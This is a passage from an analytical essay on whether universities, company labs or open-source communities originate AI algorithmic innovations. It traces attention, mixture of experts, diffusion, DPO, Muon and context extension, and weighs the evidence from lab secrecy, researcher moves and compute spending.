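Scale-dependent innovations help large developers more. If the Transformer's efficiency gain grows with compute, C, as C^0.25, a lab with 1,000 times as much compute as a university group gets about 5.6 times as large a gain from using it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for someone training models with 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the period might have improved efficiency by only a factor of 20, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

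None of this shows who is more likely to make the discovery. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, links efficiency gains to discovery, arguing that scale-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of past gains and that people needed large amounts of compute to develop and test them. The 99% figure appears to come from comparing the gains directly; on a logarithmic scale, the estimates he published with Sanderson and colleagues give 86% to 89%. Their joint paper defines scale-dependent innovations by the scale at which their benefits appear, and explicitly allows that researchers may first find them in small experiments.

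The two biggest innovations differ in how easily small experiments could reveal them. Google's team could see on a single eight-GPU machine that the Transformer was better, because it already beat older translation systems at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues later detected its steeper slope in three days on eight older GPUs. Chinchilla was much harder to find with little compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP, its better allocation saves only about a fifth of the compute, which is easy to miss, and DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP for its experiments. Weighted by efficiency gains, the Transformer gets more than four times as much credit as Chinchilla.

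Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could advance, objects that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments. He also notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though there are now fewer training runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal effects that an independent researcher would never see. That is plausible for work like Chinchilla, but Josephson doesn't trace particular discoveries to specific experiments.

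## Tracing ideas back through universities, labs and open communities

The Google team that developed the Transformer used ideas that came from universities: attention, layer normalization, byte-pair encoding and dropout (which switches off random units during training so that a model can't simply memorize the data). Giving Google full credit for the Transformer, and with it almost three-quarters of the measured efficiency gain, leaves out the people who came up with those ideas.

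Tracing an innovation means recording when it was first described, first made to work and first used successfully at large scale, along with who employed the researchers and what hardware they reported at each stage. Large-scale success here means documented use in a model or system near the largest of its kind. Original papers are the best source, since later papers often cite whichever version their authors happen to know, but even the original papers leave gaps, especially about hardware.

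### From universities to company labs

Early neural translation systems encoded each sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, and generated the translation from it. Long sentences had to fit into the same space as short ones, so their translations were poor. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, their system takes a weighted average of these vectors, cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ, where hⱼ is the vector for source word j and αᵢⱼ is its weight when the system produces word i. A small neural network sets the weights by scoring how relevant each source word is. It is trained together with the rest of the system, so the training data doesn't need labels showing which French word matches which English one.

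In models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the English-to-French translation score from 17.8 to 26.8. Moses, a conventional translation system that also used extra text, scored 33.3. A version of the attention model that trained for longer slightly beat Moses on sentences without rare words.

Dzmitry Bahdanau was at Jacobs University Bremen when he wrote "Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" with two co-authors at the University of Montréal. Their five training runs took 693 hours in total, apparently on one GPU each. They credit Alex Graves, then at the University of Toronto, with a similar method for generating handwriting in 2013. Graves's version could only move forwards through the text, which suits handwriting but not translation, because languages put words in different orders.

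Google built attention into its 2016 translation system, GNMT, which still used LSTMs. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) reports that GNMT trained for six days on 96 GPUs. Meanwhile, university researchers kept modifying attention. In 2015 Minh-Thang Luong and colleagues at Stanford tried a simpler attention score, the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. In 2016 a group at the University of Edinburgh let each word in a text attend to earlier words in that text.

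Vaswani and colleagues combined these ideas and removed the step-by-step network that nearly all earlier systems had kept. They chose the dot product because GPUs can calculate all the scores at once by multiplying matrices. However, the scores spread out as the vectors get longer. If each vector holds d independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of √d. With d = 64, the scores typically vary by about 8 in either direction, which can put nearly all the weight on one word and leave the model with almost nothing to learn from. Dividing every score by √64 = 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1. The team also ran eight smaller attention calculations side by side, so that the model could follow several relationships between words with about as much computation as a single full-size calculation.

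Attention, the Transformer's central operation, was therefore about three years old and came from universities. Google contributed the first design shown to translate well with attention alone. Google's largest model took 672 GPU-hours to train, slightly less than the Montréal group's five runs combined, though on newer chips.

Mixture-of-experts models took much longer to reach a large scale. They began at MIT and the University of Toronto in 1991, when *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, divided a vowel-recognition task among several very simple networks, called experts. Another network, the gate, learned how much weight to give each expert's answer. *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, by Nowlan and Hinton, compared the design with a single ordinary network on vowel recognition and found that the mixture could learn interesting ways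 to divide the task. The gate gave every expert some weight, so all of them had to run on every example and the design saved no computation.

Between 2013 and 2015 several researchers, including Yoshua Bengio's group in Montréal, proposed running only part of a network on each example. Shazeer and colleagues say that none of this work had shown large gains in practice. Their version calculates y = Σ G(x)ᵢEᵢ(x), where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and G(x)ᵢ is the weight the gate gives it. It keeps only the few largest weights and sets the others to zero, so the computer can skip the experts with zero weight.

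Splitting a batch of examples among experts leaves each with very few, but GPUs work efficiently only on large batches. If a chip has 1,024 examples and sends each to four of 256 experts, the average expert gets 16. Shazeer and colleagues pooled the examples from all their chips, so with 16 chips the average expert would get 256. The gate also tended to favour the same few experts, which then learned faster and were chosen even more often. Without a correction, the busiest expert received nearly 18 times the average load. Adding a penalty for uneven use cut this to as little as 1.07 times the average and improved the model's predictions.

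These fixes allowed the team to train models with up to 137 billion parameters. A translation model trained for six days on 64 GPUs beat GNMT. Six of the seven authors worked at Google Brain, and the other was a student at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. One of the six, Geoffrey Hinton, had helped write the 1991 paper at Toronto. The affiliations show the idea passing from universities to a company, but one of its inventors had moved too.

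The idea behind diffusion models, which generate most AI images, came from physics. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues gradually destroyed the structure in their data, then trained a model to reverse the process. The trained model can start from pure noise and produce something new. All four researchers were at Stanford or Berkeley, and they released their code.

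Early diffusion models produced small images that were not very good. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley simplified the training. They mixed an image x with random noise ε in known proportions, giving √a·x + √(1 − a)·ε, and trained a network to predict the noise. With a = 0.25, for example, the picture keeps half its original strength and is hard to make out. The network is trained on every level of noise, then generates an image by removing noise in a thousand small steps. The Berkeley team used Google chips that it described as roughly equal to eight GPUs, and its images were competitive with those from the best image generators of the time.

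OpenAI scaled up diffusion models in 2021 with GLIDE, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that generates images from written descriptions, and followed it with DALL-E 2 in 2022. The method behind Stable Diffusion came from researchers at the universities of Munich and Heidelberg, with one co-author at the start-up Runway. They ran the diffusion process on a compressed version of the image, which reduced a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384, or 48 times fewer. Stability AI then paid for a training run on 256 GPUs. The public first encountered diffusion models as company products, although university researchers had supplied the original idea, the simpler training method and the compression.

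### University methods that labs adopted directly

Meta and DeepSeek could use FlashAttention almost as published, because it gives the same answers as ordinary attention. In 2018, two Nvidia researchers published the trick behind its key calculation, which is to keep a running maximum and a running sum. The Stanford-led team behind FlashAttention saw how much memory traffic this could save and built a fast program around it. Companies later joined the work, and the 2024 version, FlashAttention-3, had authors at Nvidia, Meta and the start-up Together AI as well as Princeton.

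Direct preference optimization (DPO) also addressed a question that companies had raised. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers developed a way to train models on human preferences. People choose the better of two answers, a second model learns from their choices to give answers a score called the reward, and reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce high-scoring answers. Developers penalize the main model for moving too far from its starting point, to keep it from producing nonsense that happens to score well.

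Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford showed in 2023 that the reward model was unnecessary. With a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting model, the best possible model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. An answer's reward therefore equals β·log(new probability / old probability) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the question. The constant cancels when comparing two answers, so developers can train the main model directly by raising the probability of the answers people preferred relative to those they rejected.

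The Stanford experiments used models with up to about 6 billion parameters. Within six months, the non-profit institute Ai2 and the University of Washington had applied DPO to a model with 70 billion parameters. In 2024, Meta used it for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion. A university group had solved a problem that companies posed, and companies then proved the solution at the largest scale.

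### Work done mainly inside companies

Companies have dominated research on scaling laws from the start. In 1993 Corinna Cortes and colleagues at AT&T's Bell Labs fitted curves to the errors of small classifiers to predict how the classifiers would perform with more data. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found that errors in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition all fell along similar curves, called power laws, as data grew.

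OpenAI's 2020 study extended the idea to Transformers. With enough data, their loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in N cuts the loss by about 16%. A developer can fit this curve to small models and use it to estimate the loss of a larger one. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 soon afterwards, the loss stayed close to the predicted curve for another hundredfold increase in compute. Jared Kaplan, the study's first author, listed affiliations with both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, but most of his co-authors worked only for OpenAI.

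Reasoning models have more mixed origins. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and three colleagues at Stanford, one of whom also worked at Google, published a method called STaR. They prompted a language model to write out its reasoning before answering, and kept the reasoning only when the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, they gave the model the correct answer and prompted it for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on the successful examples and repeated the process. On a test of common-sense questions, a 6-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.5%, close to the 73% scored by a version of GPT-3 about thirty times larger.

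STaR is a simple relative of reinforcement learning, since it trains a model on its own successful solutions. Later the same year, DeepMind researchers applied reinforcement learning more directly to school mathematics problems. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On a difficult American mathematics contest, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for the company's GPT-4o. OpenAI didn't publish the algorithm or the hardware, so outsiders can't say exactly what o1 added to earlier work.

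DeepSeek published much more about its R1 model in January 2025. It trained a first version, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers and a required format, without first showing the model any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on the same contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek later reported that this training took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips.

Epoch AI credits modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models to OpenAI and Google. Those companies were the first to make them succeed at large scale, but the underlying ideas were first stated elsewhere. Attention and STaR both came from university groups. Scaling laws came from corporate labs, but Bell Labs and Baidu described them before OpenAI did.

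Ideas can also travel back from companies to universities. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a large advance in predicting protein shapes. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team, knowing only the broad outline of the design, built a similar system called RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The team worked out many of the details independently, but would get no credit in a count of who stated each idea first.

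### What open-source communities contributed

The Muon optimizer came out of a public race to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Each record-holder publishes their code. According to the project's notes, reproduced by Trendshift, many contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to three. They borrowed freely from companies' work, such as rotary embeddings and a trick from Google's Gemma 2 model. Keller Jordan's switch from AdamW to Muon in October 2024 made training about 1.35 times faster.

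Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, changed how training updates each layer. The table of proposed changes to a layer can be split into independent directions, each with its own strength. A few strong directions usually dominate, so Muon makes all the strengths roughly equal to let rarer directions have an effect. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so Muon applies the formula 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵ to every strength x five times, which a GPU can do with ordinary matrix multiplication. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two, then moves between about 0.7 and 1.1, which is close enough to equal for training to work well.

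Muon's central idea dates back to at least 2015, when David Carlson and other university researchers equalized updates in this way for different kinds of network. Another academic group tried a method closely related to Muon in 2022 but reported that a well-tuned standard optimizer beat it. The "open-source community" behind Muon was a loose team that included academics and a businessman. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse at MIT had recommended the fast approximation, and both became co-authors of Muon. Yuchen Jin, a co-founder of a company that rents out GPUs, provided most of the computing time.

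Researchers have published many optimizers that supposedly beat AdamW, mostly because they had not tuned AdamW properly for the comparison. The race guarded against this because its code was public, so anyone who could make AdamW work better than Muon could switch to AdamW and take the record. Seven people set the next 12 records, and all of them kept Muon.

Jordan's team had tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and did not know whether Muon would work in much larger ones. Muon needs a layer's whole table of updates at once, which is awkward when the table is spread over many chips. Another problem is that larger tables get smaller changes. In a table with A rows and B columns, equalizing the strengths gives the entries a typical size of 1/√max(A, B), which is 1/64 for a table of 1,024 by 4,096.

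Moonshot AI multiplied each Muon update to an A × B table by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which makes the update's typical size 0.2 for every table, about the same as AdamW's. The company claims to be the first to have scaled up Muon, in its notes on *Moonlight-A3B*, a 16-billion-parameter model from early 2025. It used Muon again later that year for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

*Dion3* (2026) attributes part of this success to three conditions: the training software of the time happened to keep most of each table together, Kimi K2's many small experts kept the tables small, and Moonshot's way of dividing the model spread Muon's work across the chips with little communication. Newer releases of the software no longer keep the tables together in this way. Muon isn't yet an easy replacement for AdamW in every large model, but there is good evidence that Moonshot's result wasn't a fluke.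 *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW in tests on two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, and that its advantage grew with larger batches.

PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, now includes both Jordan's and Moonshot's ways of scaling Muon's updates, with Jordan's as the default. Jordan and Moonshot both deserve credit for Muon's use at a trillion parameters.

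Open-source communities also found ways to make language models read longer texts. A model trained on texts of 2,048 tokens usually fails on longer ones, because rotary embedding then rotates its vectors by angles that didn't occur in training. In June 2023 a pseudonymous developer called kaiokendev suggested shrinking the position numbers. Dividing them by four, for example, maps position 8,192 to 2,048, and a little extra training adapts the model to the closer spacing. Meta researchers published the same idea within days and acknowledged the developer's post as concurrent work.

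Shrinking every position also makes neighbouring words harder to tell apart. Rotary embedding rotates some pairs of numbers quickly, which mainly separates nearby words, and others slowly, which helps with distant ones. The speeds depend on a constant called the base, normally 10,000. Another pseudonymous developer, bloc97, pointed out on Reddit that raising the base slows the slow pairs while leaving the fastest one unchanged. For a fourfold extension with vectors of 128 numbers, the new base is 10,000 × 4^(128/126), or about 40,900.

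Bowen Peng, who wrote that post as bloc97, then worked with people at the open-source groups Nous Research and EleutherAI on a more careful version called YaRN. It leaves fast pairs unchanged, fully stretches slow ones, and partly stretches those in between. DeepSeek used YaRN to extend DeepSeek-V3 to 128,000 tokens. Meta raised the base to 500,000 for Llama 3, and Barnett credits Meta with that sort of adjustment. If credit went to whoever first stated the idea, it would probably go to bloc97 instead, which would add an open-source community to Barnett's list, where there are none.

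EleutherAI helped spread rotary embedding. Its volunteers explained the method to English-speaking readers in 2021 and used it in GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, before Google adopted the method for PaLM. Stanford researchers used GPT-J in their experiments for both STaR and DPO. EleutherAI's work here doesn't count as inventing a method, so tallies of origins leave it out, but GPT-J let academics study a reasonably capable model without training their own.

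The communities relied on companies in turn. Google lent the chips for GPT-J, and the context-extension work started from LLaMA, which Meta had paid to train. People also moved between organizations. Jianlin Su, who had invented rotary embedding at Zhuiyi Technology, was working for Moonshot when he wrote an explanation of its choice of Muon, which Jordan and colleagues list.

### Scoring the cases twice

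The table lists each stage and, where researchers reported it, the hardware.

| Innovation | First statement | First working version | First large-scale success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Toronto, 2013 | Montréal and Bremen, 2014; apparently one GPU per run | Google, 2016; 96 GPUs |
| Mixture of experts | MIT and Toronto, 1991 | MIT and Toronto, 1991 | Google, 2017; 64 GPUs for translation |
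| Diffusion models | Stanford and Berkeley, 2015 | Stanford and Berkeley, 2015 | OpenAI, 2021 |
| FlashAttention | Stanford-led team, 2022 | Stanford-led team, 2022 | Meta, 2024 at the latest |
| Direct preference optimization | Stanford, 2023 | Stanford, 2023 | Meta, 2024 |
| Scaling laws | Bell Labs, 1993 | Baidu, 2017, for deep networks | OpenAI, 2020 |
| Training models to reason | Stanford-led team, 2022 | Stanford-led team, 2022 | OpenAI, 2024 |
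| Muon | University researchers, 2015 | Open-source community, 2024; eight H100s | Moonshot AI, 2025 |
| Longer context for rotary embedding | Open-source community, 2023 | Open-source community, 2023 | Meta and DeepSeek, 2024 |

Universities first stated seven of the nine innovations, and companies and open-source communities first stated one each. Companies were the first to make all nine succeed at large scale, so the academic share is either 78% or zero, depending on which milestone is used to assign credit.

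The universities' total for first statements depends on some generous choices. Someone could credit FlashAttention to Nvidia's 2018 calculation, reasoning to DeepMind's more direct use of reinforcement learning, and Muon to Jordan's team because the earlier versions weren't good enough to adopt. Universities would then have four of the nine. For large-scale work, counting a model with 70 billion parameters would give Ai2 and the University of Washington the credit for DPO, and companies would have eight. The academic share therefore ranges from four to seven for first statements and from zero to one for large-scale work, so the gap remains whichever of these choices are made.

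Both totals are also biased by their rules for assigning credit. Crediting large-scale success favours companies, while crediting the first statement of an idea favours universities, because it can go back to a time when companies did much less machine-learning research. Liang and colleagues credit the Perceptron, an early neural network, to Frank Rosenblatt at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, and the formal introduction of backpropagation to researchers in San Diego and at Carnegie Mellon University. Every innovation in the table depends on that work. Tracing them all the way back would credit universities with nearly everything and show very little about who has been inventing methods since 2017.

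The middle column, which avoids the worst of both biases, credits universities with six of the nine, open-source communities with two and companies with one. Even this column omits a lot. It credits mixtures of experts entirely to the makers of the 1991 vowel-recognition system, and doesn't credit Google for solving the problems that had limited the method to a small scale.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

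The nine cases were chosen to illustrate different routes, so these shares don't estimate how often universities, companies or communities originate important methods. Including three academic ideas that companies scaled up inevitably raises the academic share. Replacing those three with pipeline parallelism, ZeRO and multi-head latent attention would have given companies and universities four first statements each.

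All nine ideas in this table also succeeded, so it leaves out any that failed at a university because nobody there could test them properly, or that failed inside a company and never appeared in print. Suppose universities proposed 1,000 methods and companies proposed 100, and five from each group ended up in large models. A list of successes would show the same number from each, although a company proposal was ten times as likely to succeed.

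The set also leaves out recent ideas that will take decades to succeed, so its recent cases are all quick ones. Mixtures of experts took 26 years to go from classifying vowels to use in large language models, while DPO took about one year to reach Llama 3, but that difference isn't good evidence that ideas now spread much faster.

Estimating how often proposals succeed would require a sample chosen before anyone knew the results. For example, one could take every optimizer paper from 2018, record where the authors worked, and check which methods later models used. This sample would include the failures and show whether academic or company proposals were more likely to be adopted.

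## Correcting for unpublished work and unequal resources

A count like Barnett's misses unpublished work at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, three of the labs with the most compute. It also doesn't adjust for how many researchers and chips each sector had. Seven university entries out of 36 is a poor result if universities had several times as many researchers as companies, but a good one if companies had hundreds of times as much compute.

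### What the leading labs no longer publish

Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for four, according to Stanford HAI. In 2020, the numbers of models with withheld and open-source training code were about the same. Training code contains many of the details that researchers need to count innovations, such as the choice of optimizer. Outsiders can at least work out a model's architecture if they can download its parameters, but developers offered 45 of the 95 models through an API, which returns the model's answers and keeps the parameters private.

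Transparency scores, another common piece of evidence, are weaker evidence than they seem. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition added questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* compares the six companies that appeared in all three editions. Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. The index also covers subjects like copyright and how people use the models, so Anthropic's high rank doesn't mean it publishes its training recipes.

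Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Barnett relied on Meta's report for Llama 3, so he couldn't have used the same approach for Llama 4.

Some labs have also made it harder for their staff to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relays a Financial Times report, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting to protect its lead. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." If the researcher is right, a comparable Google invention would be missing from counts of published work until someone else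 discovered it, and Google might then get no credit.

Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* cites two people who said Meta's FAIR laboratory would have to put its papers through an additional review. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* reports that some employees felt the stricter rules limited their scientific freedom. Meta disputes this account, and heise online's *FAIR* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "we have not prevented researchers from publishing."

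Both stories rely mainly on anonymous employees, and extra review may delay papers without stopping them. Companies still have good reasons to publish, including, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, attracting recruits and investors and preventing competitors from patenting the same idea. DeepSeek, for example, describes its models at length. Secrecy therefore affects some labs much more than others, and two of the most secretive, OpenAI and Google, are also among the labs with the most compute.

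### How much secrecy could change the count

Secrecy can bias a count in either direction. The count is too low for industry when a lab keeps its own invention private, but it misses a useful academic innovation when a lab uses a method from a university paper without mentioning it. The second case is plausible because, as Epoch AI notes, big labs still follow the academic literature.

Suppose *h* is the number of labs' own hidden inventions and *a* is the number of academic methods they use without acknowledgment. Adding both to Barnett's list changes the universities' share from 7/36 to (7 + *a*)/(36 + *a* + *h*).

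| Hidden lab inventions | Share with no unacknowledged academic methods | With five | With ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 29% | 37% |
| 10 | 15% | 24% | 30% |
| 36 | 10% | 16% | 21% |
| 100 | 5% | 9% | 12% |

The universities' share would stay at 19% if about one in five of the missing methods came from universities. Adding 36 hidden lab inventions, as many as the entire published list, would halve that share. Adding only eight unacknowledged academic methods would raise it to a third, and adding 22 would raise it to a half.

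Universities' real share is probably somewhat lower than that, although nobody outside the labs can tell by how much. Academic methods are public, so Meta and DeepSeek could use them too, and the best ones had a good chance of getting onto Barnett's list, while labs' secret inventions had none.

Adding up each lab's secret methods would exaggerate the effect, because several labs may have made the same discovery. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have 12 secret methods, there could be anywhere from 12 to 36 different ones. If there are only 12, the academic share would be 15%.

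Competitors also work out secrets quickly. After OpenAI announced o1, several labs released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Ideas can leak through gossip and job changes, and knowing that something is possible helps other researchers decide where to look. Barnett's list has 32 entries from 2018 to 2024, or fewer than five a year. If labs had hidden another 32, and rivals had taken a year to rediscover each one, only about five would have been missing at any time. The academic share would then have been 17%.

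A rediscovery puts the method into the public record but credits the wrong people. If DeepSeek publishes something that OpenAI already had, industry's total is still correct, but the credit goes to a lab that has far less compute. If a university group publishes it first, the credit also goes to the wrong sector. Only the original lab's internal records could correct this.

Weighting innovations by their efficiency gains makes secrecy matter less, unless the secret gains are very large. Adding public data, FlashAttention and reasoning training to the Gundlach calculation gives the data work and FlashAttention 15–26% of the credit. If secret lab methods added another tenfold efficiency gain, that share would fall to 12–22%.

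### How many researchers each sector has

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, gathered 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020. They counted about 1.17 million authors, which they call implausibly high. Only 294,000 had more than one paper. Many of the others probably used machine learning once for a project in another field, and some may be duplicates caused by different spellings of a name.

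For most of their analysis, Jurowetzki and colleagues kept only the 60,701 people whose careers they could follow for at least five years. Of these, 54,113 stayed in academia (including government institutions), 1,837 were always in industry, and 4,751 moved from academia to industry. If everyone who moved is counted as an industry researcher, there were about eight academics for each person in industry.

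The ratio appears smaller in more recent data. Stanford HAI's figures for 2024 publications work out to about six academic papers for each industry paper. Maganur and Kejriwal's preprints from 2025 give a ratio of 3.5 if each mixed paper counts as half academic and half industrial. Stanford HAI also reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, and about 523,000 in total across the 21 countries in its chart, which exclude China. These counts don't separate universities from companies or include a headcount for any leading lab.

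Counting people who publish AI papers is a poor way to measure how many people work on language-model methods. Only about 53,000 of the 258,000 AI publications in 2024 concerned language processing, and many of those applied existing models. Meanwhile, an engineer who spends years making large training runs more efficient may never publish a paper. Someone who leaves a university for a secretive lab and stops publishing would still appear as an academic in publication data.

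Both problems inflate the ratio of academics to company researchers. The academic count includes everyone who publishes on AI, while the company count misses people who don't publish. Academics working on this subject may therefore outnumber company researchers by much less than 3.5 to one, if at all.

### Who moves from universities to companies

Jurowetzki and colleagues studied which academics leave for industry. They assigned each person to the institution that appeared on most of their papers in a given year, so that an internship or a short visit would not count as a move. They then used a Cox model, a standard form of survival analysis, to estimate how various traits change the chance of moving to industry at a given time. The model multiplies a baseline chance by exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …), where each x is a trait measured the year before and each β is its estimated effect.

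In a model with few other variables, researchers who published on deep learning were 76% more likely to leave in a given year (β = 0.568; exp(0.568) ≈ 1.76). The figure fell to 19% after the team controlled for citations, number of papers and position in the co-author network. Much of the apparent effect of working on deep learning therefore came from other differences between researchers, such as citation counts.

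Citations had a stronger effect. In the full model, each doubling of a researcher's total citations raised the chance of leaving by about 31%, while each additional paper in a year lowered it by about 5%. Companies apparently preferred people with a few influential papers to people with many ordinary ones. Moves also tended to come early in a career, but the estimate is too extreme to take literally, because it implies that each extra year since a person's first paper divided the chance of leaving by more than 600,000.

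The most prestigious institutions lost the most people. When AI researchers left the top five institutions in one global ranking, 25% of their moves were into industry. Some company researchers moved the other way, but the net flow was into industry and grew over time.

To estimate what happened to people after they moved, the researchers paired each mover with a similar academic who stayed. The two had the same main field, gender and number of years in the data, and similar numbers of papers and citations. If the mover left in their sixth year, the researchers gave the academic who stayed an imaginary moving date in their sixth year. They used difference-in-differences to compare the changes in the pair's citation rankings.

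Moving to industry was associated with a rise of about five percentile points, for example from the 60th percentile to the 65th. In a model that let the effect change over time, it began at about eight points and shrank by 0.7 points a year. At that rate, it would disappear after roughly a decade.

The initial rise may reflect whom companies hire rather than any effect on researchers' productivity. A company might hire someone because of an exciting new paper, whose citations then arrive after the move. If the academic in the pair had no such paper, the comparison would credit the company for work done at the university. The later decline could mean that researchers ran out of ideas or shifted to product work, or that they kept making discoveries their employers did not publish.

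Researchers' moves from universities to companies affect any count based on affiliations. A doctoral student can develop an idea for years, join Google, and publish the first working version six months later with Google as the only affiliation. The count then gives Google all the credit, although the university trained the student and supported most of the work. Since companies recruit people who are already influential, a high rate of innovation per lab researcher may partly reflect how well labs hire.

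Giving universities half the credit for every industry entry on Barnett's list, because they trained the inventors, would raise their share from 19% to 60%. This adjustment would be reasonable for judging the value of public spending on doctoral training, but it is a bad way to find out where people made their discoveries, because nearly every company researcher went to university.

### What labs and universities spend on experiments

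Epoch AI based its estimate of OpenAI's 2024 spending on press reports about documents that the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI incurred $2 billion of research compute costs in 2024 and spent $5 billion on research and development compute in total. If the period were three years, the total would be $6 billion.

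The cost of the final training runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, the largest model, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Combining the low values and then the high values gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so the conclusion that most of the money went elsewhere is more certain than the 10% share.

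In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending before selling shares.

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |
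| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $190 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $110 million |

"Everything else" includes more than experiments, so it is an upper limit on experiment compute. The figures are also in dollars, and experiments often leave chips idle while people fix errors or wait for results, so the final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for its video models. Without those models, the share is about 12%.

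OpenAI spent roughly 24 times as much as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax on everything except final training runs. The gap between companies can therefore matter as much as the gap between companies and universities.

Newer figures are larger but less detailed. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus shows $8.95 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, compared with $1.20 billion a year earlier. These estimates don't separate experiments from final runs. Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026) gives OpenAI's total spending in 2025, which is far too broad to measure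 experiment compute.

The evidence on universities is much worse. The fivefold hardware gap that Besiroglu and colleagues found at the 2021 NeurIPS conference is based on the machines that teams reported, not how long they used them, and it predates the H100. The United States and Britain have both set up national programmes to give academics more computing power, but that doesn't tell us how much academics use in total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI compute is probably outside the leading developers. That compute is spread across many kinds of user, so the academic share is still unknown.

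### Innovations per researcher and per unit of compute

Companies have between 2.1 and 4.1 times as many entries as universities on Barnett's list, depending on whether one merges the close variants and drops the in-house methods. Universities have about 3.5 to 8 times as many publishing researchers. Combining these ranges gives companies roughly 7 to 34 times as many innovations per researcher.

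That result is too weak to use. If half of company authors but only a tenth of academic authors work on methods for language models, the range falls to between 1.5 and 7. If labs also have three researchers who don't publish for each one who does, it falls to between 0.4 and 1.7, and universities could be ahead. These proportions are invented, but no available headcount rules them out. A useful estimate would require the number of people in each sector who worked on such methods, including those who found nothing.

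Universities produced about 27 to 80 times as many innovations as companies per unit of reported compute. This estimate comes from Barnett's list, where the typical company experiment used 27 times as much compute as the typical university experiment (about 80 times as much since 2022). It is better evidence than the estimate per researcher because it compares the experiments behind specific innovations. But it relies on only six university entries and leaves out failed projects, which may use most of a lab's experiment compute.

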